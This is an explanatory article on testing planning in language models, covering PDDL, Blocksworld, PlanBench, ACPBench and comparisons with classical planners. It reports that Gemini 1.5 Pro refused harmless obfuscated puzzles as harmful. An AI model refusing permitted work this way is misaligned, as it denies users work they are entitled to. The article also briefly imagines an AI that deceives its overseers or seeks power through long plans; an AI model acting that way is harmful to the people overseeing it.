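# Evaluating planning and long-horizon strategic reasoning in language models

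## What is a planning problem, and how is a plan checked?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Computer scientists have worked on programs that do this since the 1960s, and since about 2022 they have also tested whether large language models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, can do it. These models first learn to predict text. Researchers did not design the early ones to plan, so it was unclear whether they could. The tests now range from small formal puzzles, where a program can check every answer, to simulated businesses and software tasks that take a skilled person hours.

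The results matter to anyone who wants to give a model a long task, because long tasks fail when the steps come in the wrong order. They also matter to AI safety researchers, because a system that tried to gain power, or to deceive its overseers over many steps, would need to plan.

The strictest tests come from classical planning, which has exact definitions of a problem and of a correct answer. Most of the vocabulary used to discuss planning in language models comes from it.

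### The parts of a planning problem

A planning problem consists of objects, a set of facts that hold at the start (the initial state), a set of facts that should hold at the end (the goal), and the actions that can change one state into another. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) write this as $P = \langle D, I, G \rangle$ in *PlanBench*, an early planning test for language models. $D$ is the planning domain, which defines the kinds of facts that can hold in this sort of world and the actions available. $I$ is the initial state, and $G$ is the goal.

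Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects. The effects come in two lists, facts that become true (add effects) and facts that stop being true (delete effects). If the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, the next state is

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

Whatever the action does not mention stays as it was.

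The standard notation for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues proposed in 1998. PDDL splits a problem into a domain file, which defines the types of fact and the actions, and a task file, which specifies the particular objects, initial state and goal. Thousands of tasks can therefore use the same domain file.

The usual teaching example is Blocksworld. A hand moves blocks around on a table, one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack a block on another, or unstack it again. It can lift a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning that nothing sits on top of it. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, grant that the domain has little practical significance, but they also call it by far the most frequent example in the planning literature. In PDDL the stacking action looks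 like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The parameters `?x` and `?y` are placeholders for blocks. With three blocks, choosing two different ones for `?x` and `?y` gives six concrete actions. The precondition requires that the hand is holding `?x` and that `?y` is clear. The first three effects are the add effects: `?x` is on `?y`, `?x` is clear, and the hand is empty. The two entries beginning with `not` are the delete effects. The last one makes `?y` no longer clear, which causes most of the difficulty in Blocksworld.

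### A worked example

Take three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The body of the task file is short:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
       (clear b) (clear c) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

Six actions solve it.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
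| 1 | unstack C from A | hand holds C; A and B on the table, both clear |
| 2 | put down C | all three on the table and clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up B | hand holds B; A and C on the table, both clear |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up A | hand holds A; B on C; C on the table; B clear |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B, B on C, C on the table; A clear; hand empty |

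Planning programs that finish one part of a goal before starting on the other failed to find the shortest plan for even this simple-looking example. Suppose a planner begins with "A on B". It moves C to the table, picks up A and stacks it on B. Now B has to go onto C, but the hand can lift only clear blocks, and A is on top of B. The planner has to put A back on the table, move B onto C, and then stack A on B again, using ten actions where six would do. Starting with "B on C" also takes ten, because B then sits on C while C still sits on A, and the planner has to take the pile apart to reach A.

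The short plan interleaves the two parts. Its first two actions clear A, which is needed for "A on B". The next two finish "B on C" before the plan returns to A. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) credits Allen Brown with devising the puzzle and Gerald Sussman with popularising it, which is why it is called Sussman's anomaly.

### How a verifier checks a plan

A verifier can check a plan without knowing how to solve the problem. It starts from the initial state and takes the proposed actions in order. For each action, it checks whether all the preconditions hold in the current state. If they do, it removes the delete effects from the state, inserts the add effects and moves to the next action. After the last action, it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. The table above shows these steps worked by hand.

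Most researchers check plans with a program called VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for a planning contest in which the competing programs had produced several thousand plans, too many for people to inspect (*VAL*, 2004). It also settled arguments about what PDDL means. Few people read the language's formal definition closely, but running a small plan through VAL shows how a disputed rule works in practice.

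A plan can fail because one of its steps cannot be executed or because it does not reach the goal, and benchmark results often count these failures separately. In the example, a plan that opens with "pick up A" is not executable, since C is on A and the precondition `(clear a)` is false. VAL rejects this plan at the first step and, according to its documentation, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, can also report which fact would have to change for the action to go through. A plan that stops after step 4 is executable but still wrong, because A is not yet on B.

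A plan that passes both checks is valid. Validity is all-or-nothing, so a 200-step plan with one illegal action in the middle fails, however sensible the rest is. Any legal sequence of actions that reaches the goal is valid, even if it is needlessly long, like the ten-action detours above.

### Valid plans and shortest plans

A plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower total cost. When every action has the same cost, this means no other plan is shorter. In the example, the minimum is six actions. Gupta and Nau count the blocks whose starting positions are incompatible with the goal, where a block's position includes everything underneath it. Each of those blocks must move at least once. All three blocks in the example are out of place, so at least three moves are needed, and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down.

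A sample answer in Valmeekam and colleagues shows that a valid plan isn't always the shortest one. Red sits on blue, yellow sits on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, moved red to the table, and then stacked orange on red. This plan is valid and takes six actions. But red was already clear, so it could have stayed on blue, which would have reduced the plan to four actions, the fewest possible.

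Most planning tests for language models ask only for a valid plan, which is called satisficing planning. The usual score is coverage, the number of problems for which a system found a valid plan. Coverage does not penalize wasteful plans.

### How dedicated planners work

A classical planner is a search program. It reads the PDDL files, starts from the initial state, and works out which states it can reach with one action, then with two, and so on until a state satisfies the goal. This is easy with three blocks, since there are only 22 states. But ten blocks can be arranged in almost 59 million ways, not counting states where the hand is holding a block, and competition problems are much larger. So planners need a way to decide which states to explore first.

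Search-based planners use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a given state is from the goal. One family of heuristics ignores delete effects, so a fact stays true once it becomes true. This makes the problem much easier to reason about. The version called $h_{\text{add}}$ gives a fact the value zero if it already holds. Otherwise, the value is one plus the smallest sum of precondition values among the actions that add the fact. The estimate for a state is the sum of the values of all the goal facts.

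In the starting state of the example, "B on C" costs 2 (pick up B, stack it) and "A on B" costs 3 (unstack C, pick up A, stack it). These add up to an estimate of 5, but the true cost is 6. The estimate omits putting C down because, with delete effects ignored, the hand still counts as empty while it holds C.

What the estimate ignores can also send a planner in the wrong direction. Once all three blocks are on the table, the estimate is 4 if the hand picks up A next and 5 if it picks up B, but the true remaining distances are 5 and 3. A planner that always follows the lowest estimate will therefore try picking up A first, which is the anomaly's false start. This does little harm because the planner is searching a model of the blocks. It abandons the unproductive branch, returns to the other one, and leaves the detour out of the plan it prints.

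The estimates are good on average. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared $h_{\text{add}}$ with the true length of the shortest plan in three domains and found a mean rank correlation of 0.93, well above that of a learned model they built for the purpose. They could only use problems small enough to solve by exhaustive search, so the result is weaker evidence about very large ones.

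Planners of this kind compete in the International Planning Competition, which runs alongside the field's main conference and compares systems on shared benchmark problems. The 2023 edition had separate tracks for classical planning, planners that learn, problems involving chance or numbers, and hierarchical tasks. Language models are now also tested on its domains and compared with its winners. For instance, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compare models with LAMA, a long-standing baseline, and two winners from 2023. They note that, unlike these planners, a language model comes with no guarantee that its plans are valid (soundness) or that it will find a plan whenever one exists (completeness). They therefore run every plan from a model through VAL before counting it.

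### How hard planning is

Planning is very hard in general. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that, for the plain form of planning described above, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete (STRIPS is the older formalism at PDDL's core). This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than the better-known NP-complete ones, though nobody has proved it.

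Planning is difficult because plans can be very long. A problem with $n$ facts can have up to $2^n$ states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through an exponential number of them, so even writing it down may be infeasible. Bylander argues that a modest amount of memory is still enough to determine whether a plan exists. To check whether a plan of length $N$ leads from one state to another, the computer tries every possible halfway state and repeats the check on each half, with length $N/2$. These checks nest only about $\log_2 N$ deep, so the computer has to remember only about that many states at once, though the search may take impractically long.

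The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when actions are simplified to two preconditions and two effects each. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) still listed it as unknown whether the problem becomes NP-complete when each action has only one precondition and one effect.

These statements are about the worst case, and the domains people use for testing can be far easier. Blocksworld is the clearest example. Any Blocksworld problem can be solved without search by unstacking everything onto the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau show that this method needs at most two moves per block and that a computer can write out the plan in time proportional to the size of the problem. In the worked example the method produces the optimal plan, and in the coloured-block problem it would give the same six-action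 plan as GPT-4.

Gupta and Nau proved that finding the *shortest* Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from what they call deadlock. Suppose A sits on C and D sits on E, and the goal is A on E and D on C. Neither block can go to its destination until the other has moved, so one of them has to wait on the table. With a single deadlock, either block will do. In a large problem, many deadlocks overlap and one well-chosen block may resolve several at once, so the computation needed to pick the smallest set of blocks to set aside grows very quickly. Surprisingly, Sussman's anomaly doesn't contribute to this difficulty, because a simple procedure that moves a block to its final place whenever it can solves the anomaly optimally.

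Even then, getting close to the optimum takes little computation. The same simple procedure never needs more than twice the minimum number of moves. Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, report programs that solve problems with ten thousand blocks in a second and on average use well under twice the minimum number of moves.

Textbooks and papers have described the unstack-and-rebuild recipe for decades. A system that has learned it can produce valid Blocksworld plans of any size without search, as long as it keeps accurate track of the blocks. High coverage in Blocksworld alone is therefore weak evidence that a system could plan in a domain without such a recipe. Requiring optimal plans makes the test much harder than requiring only valid ones.

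### What the classical setting assumes

The precision of all this comes at a price. *Automated Planning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, lists eight assumptions behind the classical model. The slides also take it for granted that the planner receives a description of how its world works. For language models, these conditions matter most:

- The rules are known. The planner has a complete and correct description of what every action does.
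- The planner has full information about the current state.
- Outcomes are certain, so a block never slips out of the hand.
- The goal is fixed, and a state either satisfies it or does not.
- Nothing changes unless the planner acts. In particular, there are no opponents.

The model also leaves out how long actions take, and the planner can finish the whole plan before the first action. Hardly any real jobs are like this. If outcomes are uncertain, the plan needs branches for when something goes wrong, rather than a fixed list of steps. If the world can change by itself, someone has to keep checking whether the plan still makes sense and revise it when it doesn't.

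Research on language models often discusses two kinds of system, reasoning models and agents. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to work through a long chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for answers that turn out to be right). In its chain of thought, it can try a line of action, find a problem and go back, somewhat as a search program does. An agent is a language model running in a loop, where it takes an action through a tool such as a web browser or a command line, sees the result, and then chooses the next action. The terms overlap because many agents use a reasoning model. A reasoning model that answers a PDDL problem in one go is still in the classical setting, where the whole plan is fixed in advance, while an agent can start with an incomplete plan and repair it as it acts.

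Strategic reasoning is planning without most of the assumptions above. The planner has to account for delayed effects, hidden information, and other people or programs that respond to its actions. For example, a shop's price cut may seem successful for a week and then start a price war. A verifier can't step through a business plan to establish that it is valid, because there is no complete list of preconditions and effects to check it against. Evaluators have to run or simulate the plan and look at the result, and a good result may be partly due to luck.

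## What did the first planning benchmarks test, and why did early models fail?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University released PlanBench, the first benchmark built to test planning in language models, in June 2022. At the time, most claims about the models' planning rested on everyday tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues objected that such tasks make it hard to tell whether a model is planning or recalling its training text. They used classical planning problems because a program could generate them in bulk and check every answer without human judgement.

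### What PlanBench contains

PlanBench started with two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics. The 600 Blocksworld problems have three to five blocks, and their shortest solutions take 2 to 16 actions. The 285 Logistics problems involve moving packages by truck within cities and by aeroplane between them.

A program makes each question by generating a random problem in PDDL and using fixed templates to turn each fact and action into English. The prompt gives the rules, one solved problem, and a new problem for which the model must write a plan, with one action per line. A second program converts the model's answer into PDDL and passes it to VAL. If the second program can't find a plan in the answer, the answer counts as wrong.

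Writing a plan is only one of eight tasks. The table gives Blocksworld scores for GPT-4 and InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Each row covers 600 questions, except the generalisation row, which covers 500.

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write a valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Optimal planning | Write a plan with the lowest possible cost | 33.0% | 5.8% |
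| Plan verification | Decide whether a plan works and, if not, name the fault | 58.6% | 12.0% |
| Execution reasoning | Give the state after a sequence of actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Generalisation | Extend the pattern of an example plan to a new problem | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem that needs only the first part of the example plan | 65.3% | 17.0% |
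| Goal reformulation | Solve the example problem again with its goal facts reordered | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| | The same, with some goal facts removed | 87.0% | 77.8% |
| | The same, with goal facts added | 58.0% | 60.5% |

When only the order of the goal facts changes, the correct plan is already in the prompt and the model can copy it. InstructGPT-3 seems to have done this, since it solved 78% of these questions but only 7% of new problems. GPT-4 did no better on the reordered goals. When the goal gains extra facts, the copied plan may no longer reach it, and both models' scores dropped to about 60%.

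### Mystery Blocksworld

PlanBench also includes obfuscated versions of its domains, because a model might rely on everyday knowledge of words like "block" and "stack" instead of using the rules in the prompt. Drew McDermott had already put disguised domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the competing planners did not depend on knowing a particular domain.

Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names with misleading words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", putting down becomes "succumb" and stacking becomes "overcome". A clear block has "province", and a block in the hand has "pain". In PDDL, the stacking action now looks like this:

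```
(:action overcome
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (pain ?x) (province ?y))
  :effect (and (craves ?x ?y) (province ?x) (harmony)
               (not (pain ?x)) (not (province ?y))))
```

With the actions renamed, the six-action solution to Sussman's anomaly is "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B." Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names. In both versions, the prompt still states every rule, and the renamed problem is identical to the original for a classical planner.

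### The early scores

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on both versions with several kinds of prompt. A one-shot prompt contains one solved example, while a zero-shot prompt contains none. A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out intermediate steps, in this case the state before and after each action and why the action is allowed. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati published scores for ten ordinary models, meaning those without the extra training that makes a reasoning model. The table combines results from the two studies.

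| Model | Prompt | Blocksworld (of 600) | Mystery (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | one-shot | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | one-shot | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | one-shot | 206 | 26 |
| GPT-4 | zero-shot | 210 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | chain of thought | 214 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | one-shot | 346 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | zero-shot | 356 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | zero-shot | 376 | 5 |

The best ordinary model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems but under 1% of the same problems in Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the original words with misleading ones. No model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld with either zero-shot or one-shot prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery Blocksworld score because it refused to answer on the grounds that doing so would be harmful. When random strings replaced the misleading words, GPT-4 solved 12 problems with an example in the prompt and none without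 one.

For comparison, 50 people in the 2023 study each tried one ordinary Blocksworld problem. Thirty-nine of them found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal. The participants did not try the Mystery version, so the study doesn't show how much the renaming would have hurt people's performance.

### How the plans went wrong

Many of GPT-4's plans contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, and others ended without reaching the goal. To see how serious the errors were, Valmeekam and colleagues regraded the Blocksworld plans under looser rules, ignoring delete effects, then preconditions, then both.

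With both ignored, every action is legal at any time, and a goal fact holds as long as some action in the plan adds it. About 39% of the plans still failed, because they were missing a necessary action. For example, a plan meant to put A on B might never stack A on B. So a good share of the failures weren't caused by the order of the steps, which is supposed to be the hard part of planning.

### The retrieval explanation

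Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argued that these models do not plan. A model trained to predict the next word builds a likely continuation of the prompt from patterns in its training text, which Kambhampati calls "universal approximate retrieval". It is approximate because the model reconstructs a plan word by word, and can mix pieces of different plans, instead of looking up a stored plan as a database would.

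In this account, a planner must know which actions exist and what they do, and must combine them so that no step undoes what another step needs. The web is full of knowledge about actions and their effects. Kambhampati thinks many published claims about planning confused this knowledge with the ability to combine actions, because the steps in the tasks hardly interfered with each other or because people quietly fixed the conflicts. In a wedding plan, for example, conflicts can go unnoticed if nobody intends to follow the plan step by step.

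The main evidence is the collapse under renaming. A system that worked from the stated rules would not care what the actions are called. Several smaller findings point the same way:

- When the researchers gave GPT-4 a key for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary Blocksworld, it still solved only 10% of the problems. GPT-4 could translate, and it could solve a third of the ordinary problems, but it could not combine the two.
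- InstructGPT-3 often lost problems it had solved when the researchers replaced the example plan in the prompt with a different one.
- GPT-4 was not reliably better at problems with short solutions, though a search program finds those much easier.

If this explanation was right, more training text should help with plans about blocks, which people write about, but do little for plans about "province" and "pain". Consistent with this, the best Blocksworld result rose from about 35% to 62.6% between 2023 and 2024, while Mystery scores stayed near zero. Kambhampati also expected models to be poor judges of their own plans, since each judgement would be another retrieved guess. Two studies from his laboratory found that models performed worse when they checked and revised their own answers.

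Kambhampati joked in a footnote that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, a simple planning problem would stop it. But in September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 52.8% of the Mystery problems. Valmeekam and colleagues put o1-preview in a new category, "approximate reasoner", and continued to explain the performance of ordinary models as retrieval.

A weakness of the explanation is that high scores are hardly evidence against it. Kambhampati grants that further fine-tuning (extra training on a particular kind of task) might improve the plans, but says this would only turn planning into recall. He may be right, but then only success on problems unlike the training data could refute the explanation, and outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. The renaming result also fits a milder view, in which the models did some real reasoning but relied on the meanings of words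 to keep track of it.

### Prompts, formats and missing training

Other researchers thought the early tests underestimated the models. Scores did depend on the prompt. Without an example, GPT-4 solved 210 Blocksworld problems stated in English but only 106 stated in PDDL. LLaMA 3 70B solved 205 with no example but only 76 with a worked one, which should have helped. Scores that vary this much with the prompt are an unreliable measure of underlying ability. But none of the prompts produced good results on Mystery Blocksworld. Chain of thought roughly doubled GPT-4's score there, but only to 9%.

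Fine-tuning made a bigger difference. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 800 solved Blocksworld problems, with another 200 held back for validation. The model solved 122 of the 600 test problems, up from 6 before fine-tuning. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning has limited impact, but a twentyfold gain from 800 examples could just as well suggest that the models had seen too few worked plans. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, a Google DeepMind study, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) reported gains from fine-tuning on optimal plans and from putting many more worked examples in the prompt.

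These results show that the early scores were not an upper limit. They don't show whether the models learned to plan, because practice on Blocksworld would also improve recall of Blocksworld plans. Better evidence would come from training a model in some domains and testing it in others.

### Testing the component skills

When a model writes a bad plan, it is hard to tell which skill it lacked. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024), from a research group at IBM, therefore splits planning into seven kinds of smaller questions, such as whether an action is possible in a given state. The questions cover 13 domains and come in yes/no and four-option versions. GPT-4o averaged 82% on the yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%, and 75% on multiple choice, where guessing gives 25%.

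The group then fine-tuned a small model, Granite 8B, on questions from eight of the domains. Its average multiple-choice score rose from 20% to 93% in those eight and from 17% to 71% in the five it had not trained on. The gain in the untrained domains is the best early support for the missing-training reply, since memorised answers about one domain should be little use in another. The model improved much less at producing whole plans. On PlanBench, it solved 44 of 600 Blocksworld problems after fine-tuning, up from 24, and 15 of 285 Logistics problems, up from 14, even though it had trained on component questions from both domains.

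Multiple-choice questions also overstate a model's planning ability, because a planner has to produce the possible actions itself. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, removed the options and added an eighth task, choosing the next action. The benchmark has 1,040 questions, ten per task in each domain, and programs check the answers. The researchers tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows two ordinary models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 (both 2024), and two reasoning models, o1-preview (2024) and GPT OSS 120B (2025).

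| Task | Required answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action possible in the state | 25% | 21% | 44% | 0% |
| Progression | Every fact that an action changes | 78% | 76% | 89% | 79% |
| Reachability | A fact that can never become true | 32% | 32% | 66% | 68% |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible | 1% | 5% | 12% | 13% |
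| Validation | The first illegal action in a sequence | 62% | 56% | 26% | 70% |
| Justification | The same plan without its unnecessary steps | 54% | 65% | 46% | 5% |
| Landmarks | A fact that must become true along every valid plan | 29% | 12% | 56% | 49% |
| Next action | An action that starts a shortest plan | 55% | 47% | 80% | 78% |

In Sussman's anomaly, "A is clear" is a landmark, because no plan can move A without first taking C off it. The right answer to a reachability or landmark question is sometimes that no such fact exists.

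Kokel and colleagues concluded that even the largest models were still very far from planning reliably. The poor applicability scores seem especially serious because a planner's first step is to list the possible actions.

### Weak components, valid plans

Yet o1-preview, which listed the possible actions correctly only 44% of the time, solved 97.8% of PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems. One reason for the gap is that the 44% is an average over very different domains. The model got all ten applicability questions right in Blocksworld but none in Alfworld, a set of household tasks where a state allows 66 actions on average.

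The scoring is also strict. An otherwise correct list that omits one action scores zero, even though a planner that overlooks an action can often still reach the goal by another route. With partial credit for overlap with the correct list, o1-preview's score rises to 57%, and Mixtral 8x22B, an ordinary model, rises from 10% to 38%.

Some of the low scores probably don't measure planning. GPT OSS 120B never produced a complete list of possible actions, yet 78% of the time it named an action that starts a shortest plan, and any such action must be possible. The researchers capped answers at 1,000 tokens (word fragments), or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models, which is little for a model that reasons at length before answering. On the earlier multiple-choice questions, which had no cap, o1-preview used about 5,700 tokens on average. The cap may also explain why DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did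 worse than the ordinary DeepSeek V3 on six of the eight tasks. When o1-preview gave the wrong position for the first illegal action, it was off by one in 86% of cases, which looks more like miscounting than a failure to understand the plan.

There is evidence of a real gap as well. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the ACPBench Hard questions to newer open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, under several prompting conditions. They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers hidden abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their preferred model gives the chance that respondent $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

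$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}),$$

where $\theta$ is ability, $b$ is difficulty, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in the other. This version fitted the data better than a single planning ability, after a penalty for its extra complexity.

Models' ability to reason about what an action requires and changes improved with model size and with chain of thought, but their ability to reason about the whole space of states a problem allows, which the reachability and landmark questions test, stayed nearly flat. On action reachability, models using chain of thought chose the right option 69% of the time but produced a correct answer of their own only about 3% of the time. One model's reachability score rose from 57% to 70% when the researchers gave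 it a full list of what was reachable, but fell to 35% when it had to write a program to work out the list, mostly because of errors in its code. The study did not include the largest commercial models, so the gap between the two abilities may be smaller or absent for those models.

A model can often write a valid plan without being able to work out which facts are impossible. For example, it can unstack every block and rebuild the towers knowing only what each action requires and does. The weakness should matter more in domains with dead ends, where a legal and sensible-looking action can make the goal permanently unreachable.

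## How well do reasoning models plan compared with classical planners?

o1-preview's scores on PlanBench, 97.8% on Blocksworld and 52.8% on Mystery Blocksworld, come from tests that Valmeekam and colleagues ran within a week of its release. In case the model had seen the Mystery wording in training, they also renamed everything with fresh random strings. It still solved 37.3%.

Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved every problem in all three versions, taking about a quarter of a second per problem. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on Blocksworld problems and almost two minutes on those with random names.

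### Where o1 fell short

o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. All the problems used the ordinary names, so obfuscation did not cause the drop.

The researchers also made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a goal fact that contradicted the rest. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and gave an empty plan for the other 19. With random names, it recognised 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. A classical planner with enough time and memory can prove that a problem is impossible by searching every reachable state and finding none that meets the goal.

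o1-preview was expensive too. A hundred problems cost $42.12, against $1.80 with GPT-4 and almost nothing with Fast Downward on a personal computer. OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, and the laboratory's bill for the o1 tests came to $1,897.55 in under a week. On problems like these there was no practical reason to choose the language model.

### The competition domains

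A year later, the gap between reasoning models and classical planners was much smaller. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with the planner LAMA. The 2026 version, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger planners, including the competition winner Scorpion Maidu.

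The evaluation used 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with sizes similar to the competition's. Because the tasks were new, the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each prompt contained the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The validator VAL checked every plan.

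| System | Solved, original names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | unaffected |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | unaffected |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, but that lead is too small to rank them confidently after a single attempt at each task. Still, a language model performing close to a classical planner is a large change from GPT-4's results on PlanBench.

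When random names replaced the originals, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks, which left it three behind Scorpion Maidu and still well ahead of LAMA. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Gemini recognised four of the eight domains despite the new names, so it may have applied what it already knew about them.

Scores also vary widely between domains, which the totals don't show. This table gives the 2025 models' scores on tasks with the original names, out of 45 per domain.

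| Domain | Task | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 28 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 18 | 38 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with robots | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 23 | 27 |
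| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners on the way to a gate and tighten nuts there | 15 | 45 | 30 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 22 | 16 |

GPT-5's tie with LAMA depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where GPT-5 solved 83 tasks and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122.

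Many planners have a specific weakness in the Spanner domain, where the worker can only walk forwards and each spanner tightens one nut. A heuristic that ignores delete effects treats a used spanner as still usable, so it counts one spanner as enough for every nut. The planner therefore moves the worker past the other spanners to the gate, and the worker cannot go back for them. A person reading the rules would see at once that the worker should pick up enough spanners on the way. A model's win over these planners in Spanner is thus partly due to the planners' weakness.

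Small differences within a domain may be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28 Blocksworld tasks with random names but only 21 with the original names, and renaming is very unlikely to have made the tasks easier.

Luck is a less plausible explanation for the length of the plans, because the models produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps, and one of 1,729.

### What produced the gain?

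One possible explanation is that developers now train models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and planning problems are also easy to check. Another is the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers. A third is that models have learned recipes for some domains, such as unstacking all the blocks and rebuilding in Blocksworld. These explanations overlap, since models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and a model following a recipe still has to keep track of the blocks.

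Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, tested the effect of longer reasoning within a single model by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and then on. It solved 54 of 93 problems with extended thinking off and 59 with it on, and four of the five extra solutions were in Blocksworld. The gain is modest, but the prompt asked for a written reason for every action in both modes, so the model did some reasoning even with extended thinking off.

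Token counts suggest that Gemini 3 Pro solves Blocksworld problems by simulating the plan step by step. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that the model used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, over a wide range of problems. Failed attempts clustered at the high end of token use, as one would expect if the model simulates each step and eventually runs out of tokens. Summaries of its reasoning also fit this explanation, since they show the model listing the blocks on top of the one it needs and then clearing them in order. Google releases only these summaries, so the evidence about the model's method is indirect.

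o1-preview's reasoning, by contrast, levelled off as problems got harder. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected a limit on its reasoning tokens, which may have held its scores down.

More room to think does not always help. Huang and colleagues gave open-weight models an explicit search routine, with files for states still to explore, states already visited, and dead ends. Of the eight models that could use the files properly, seven were no more accurate overall with the routine than with ordinary chain of thought.

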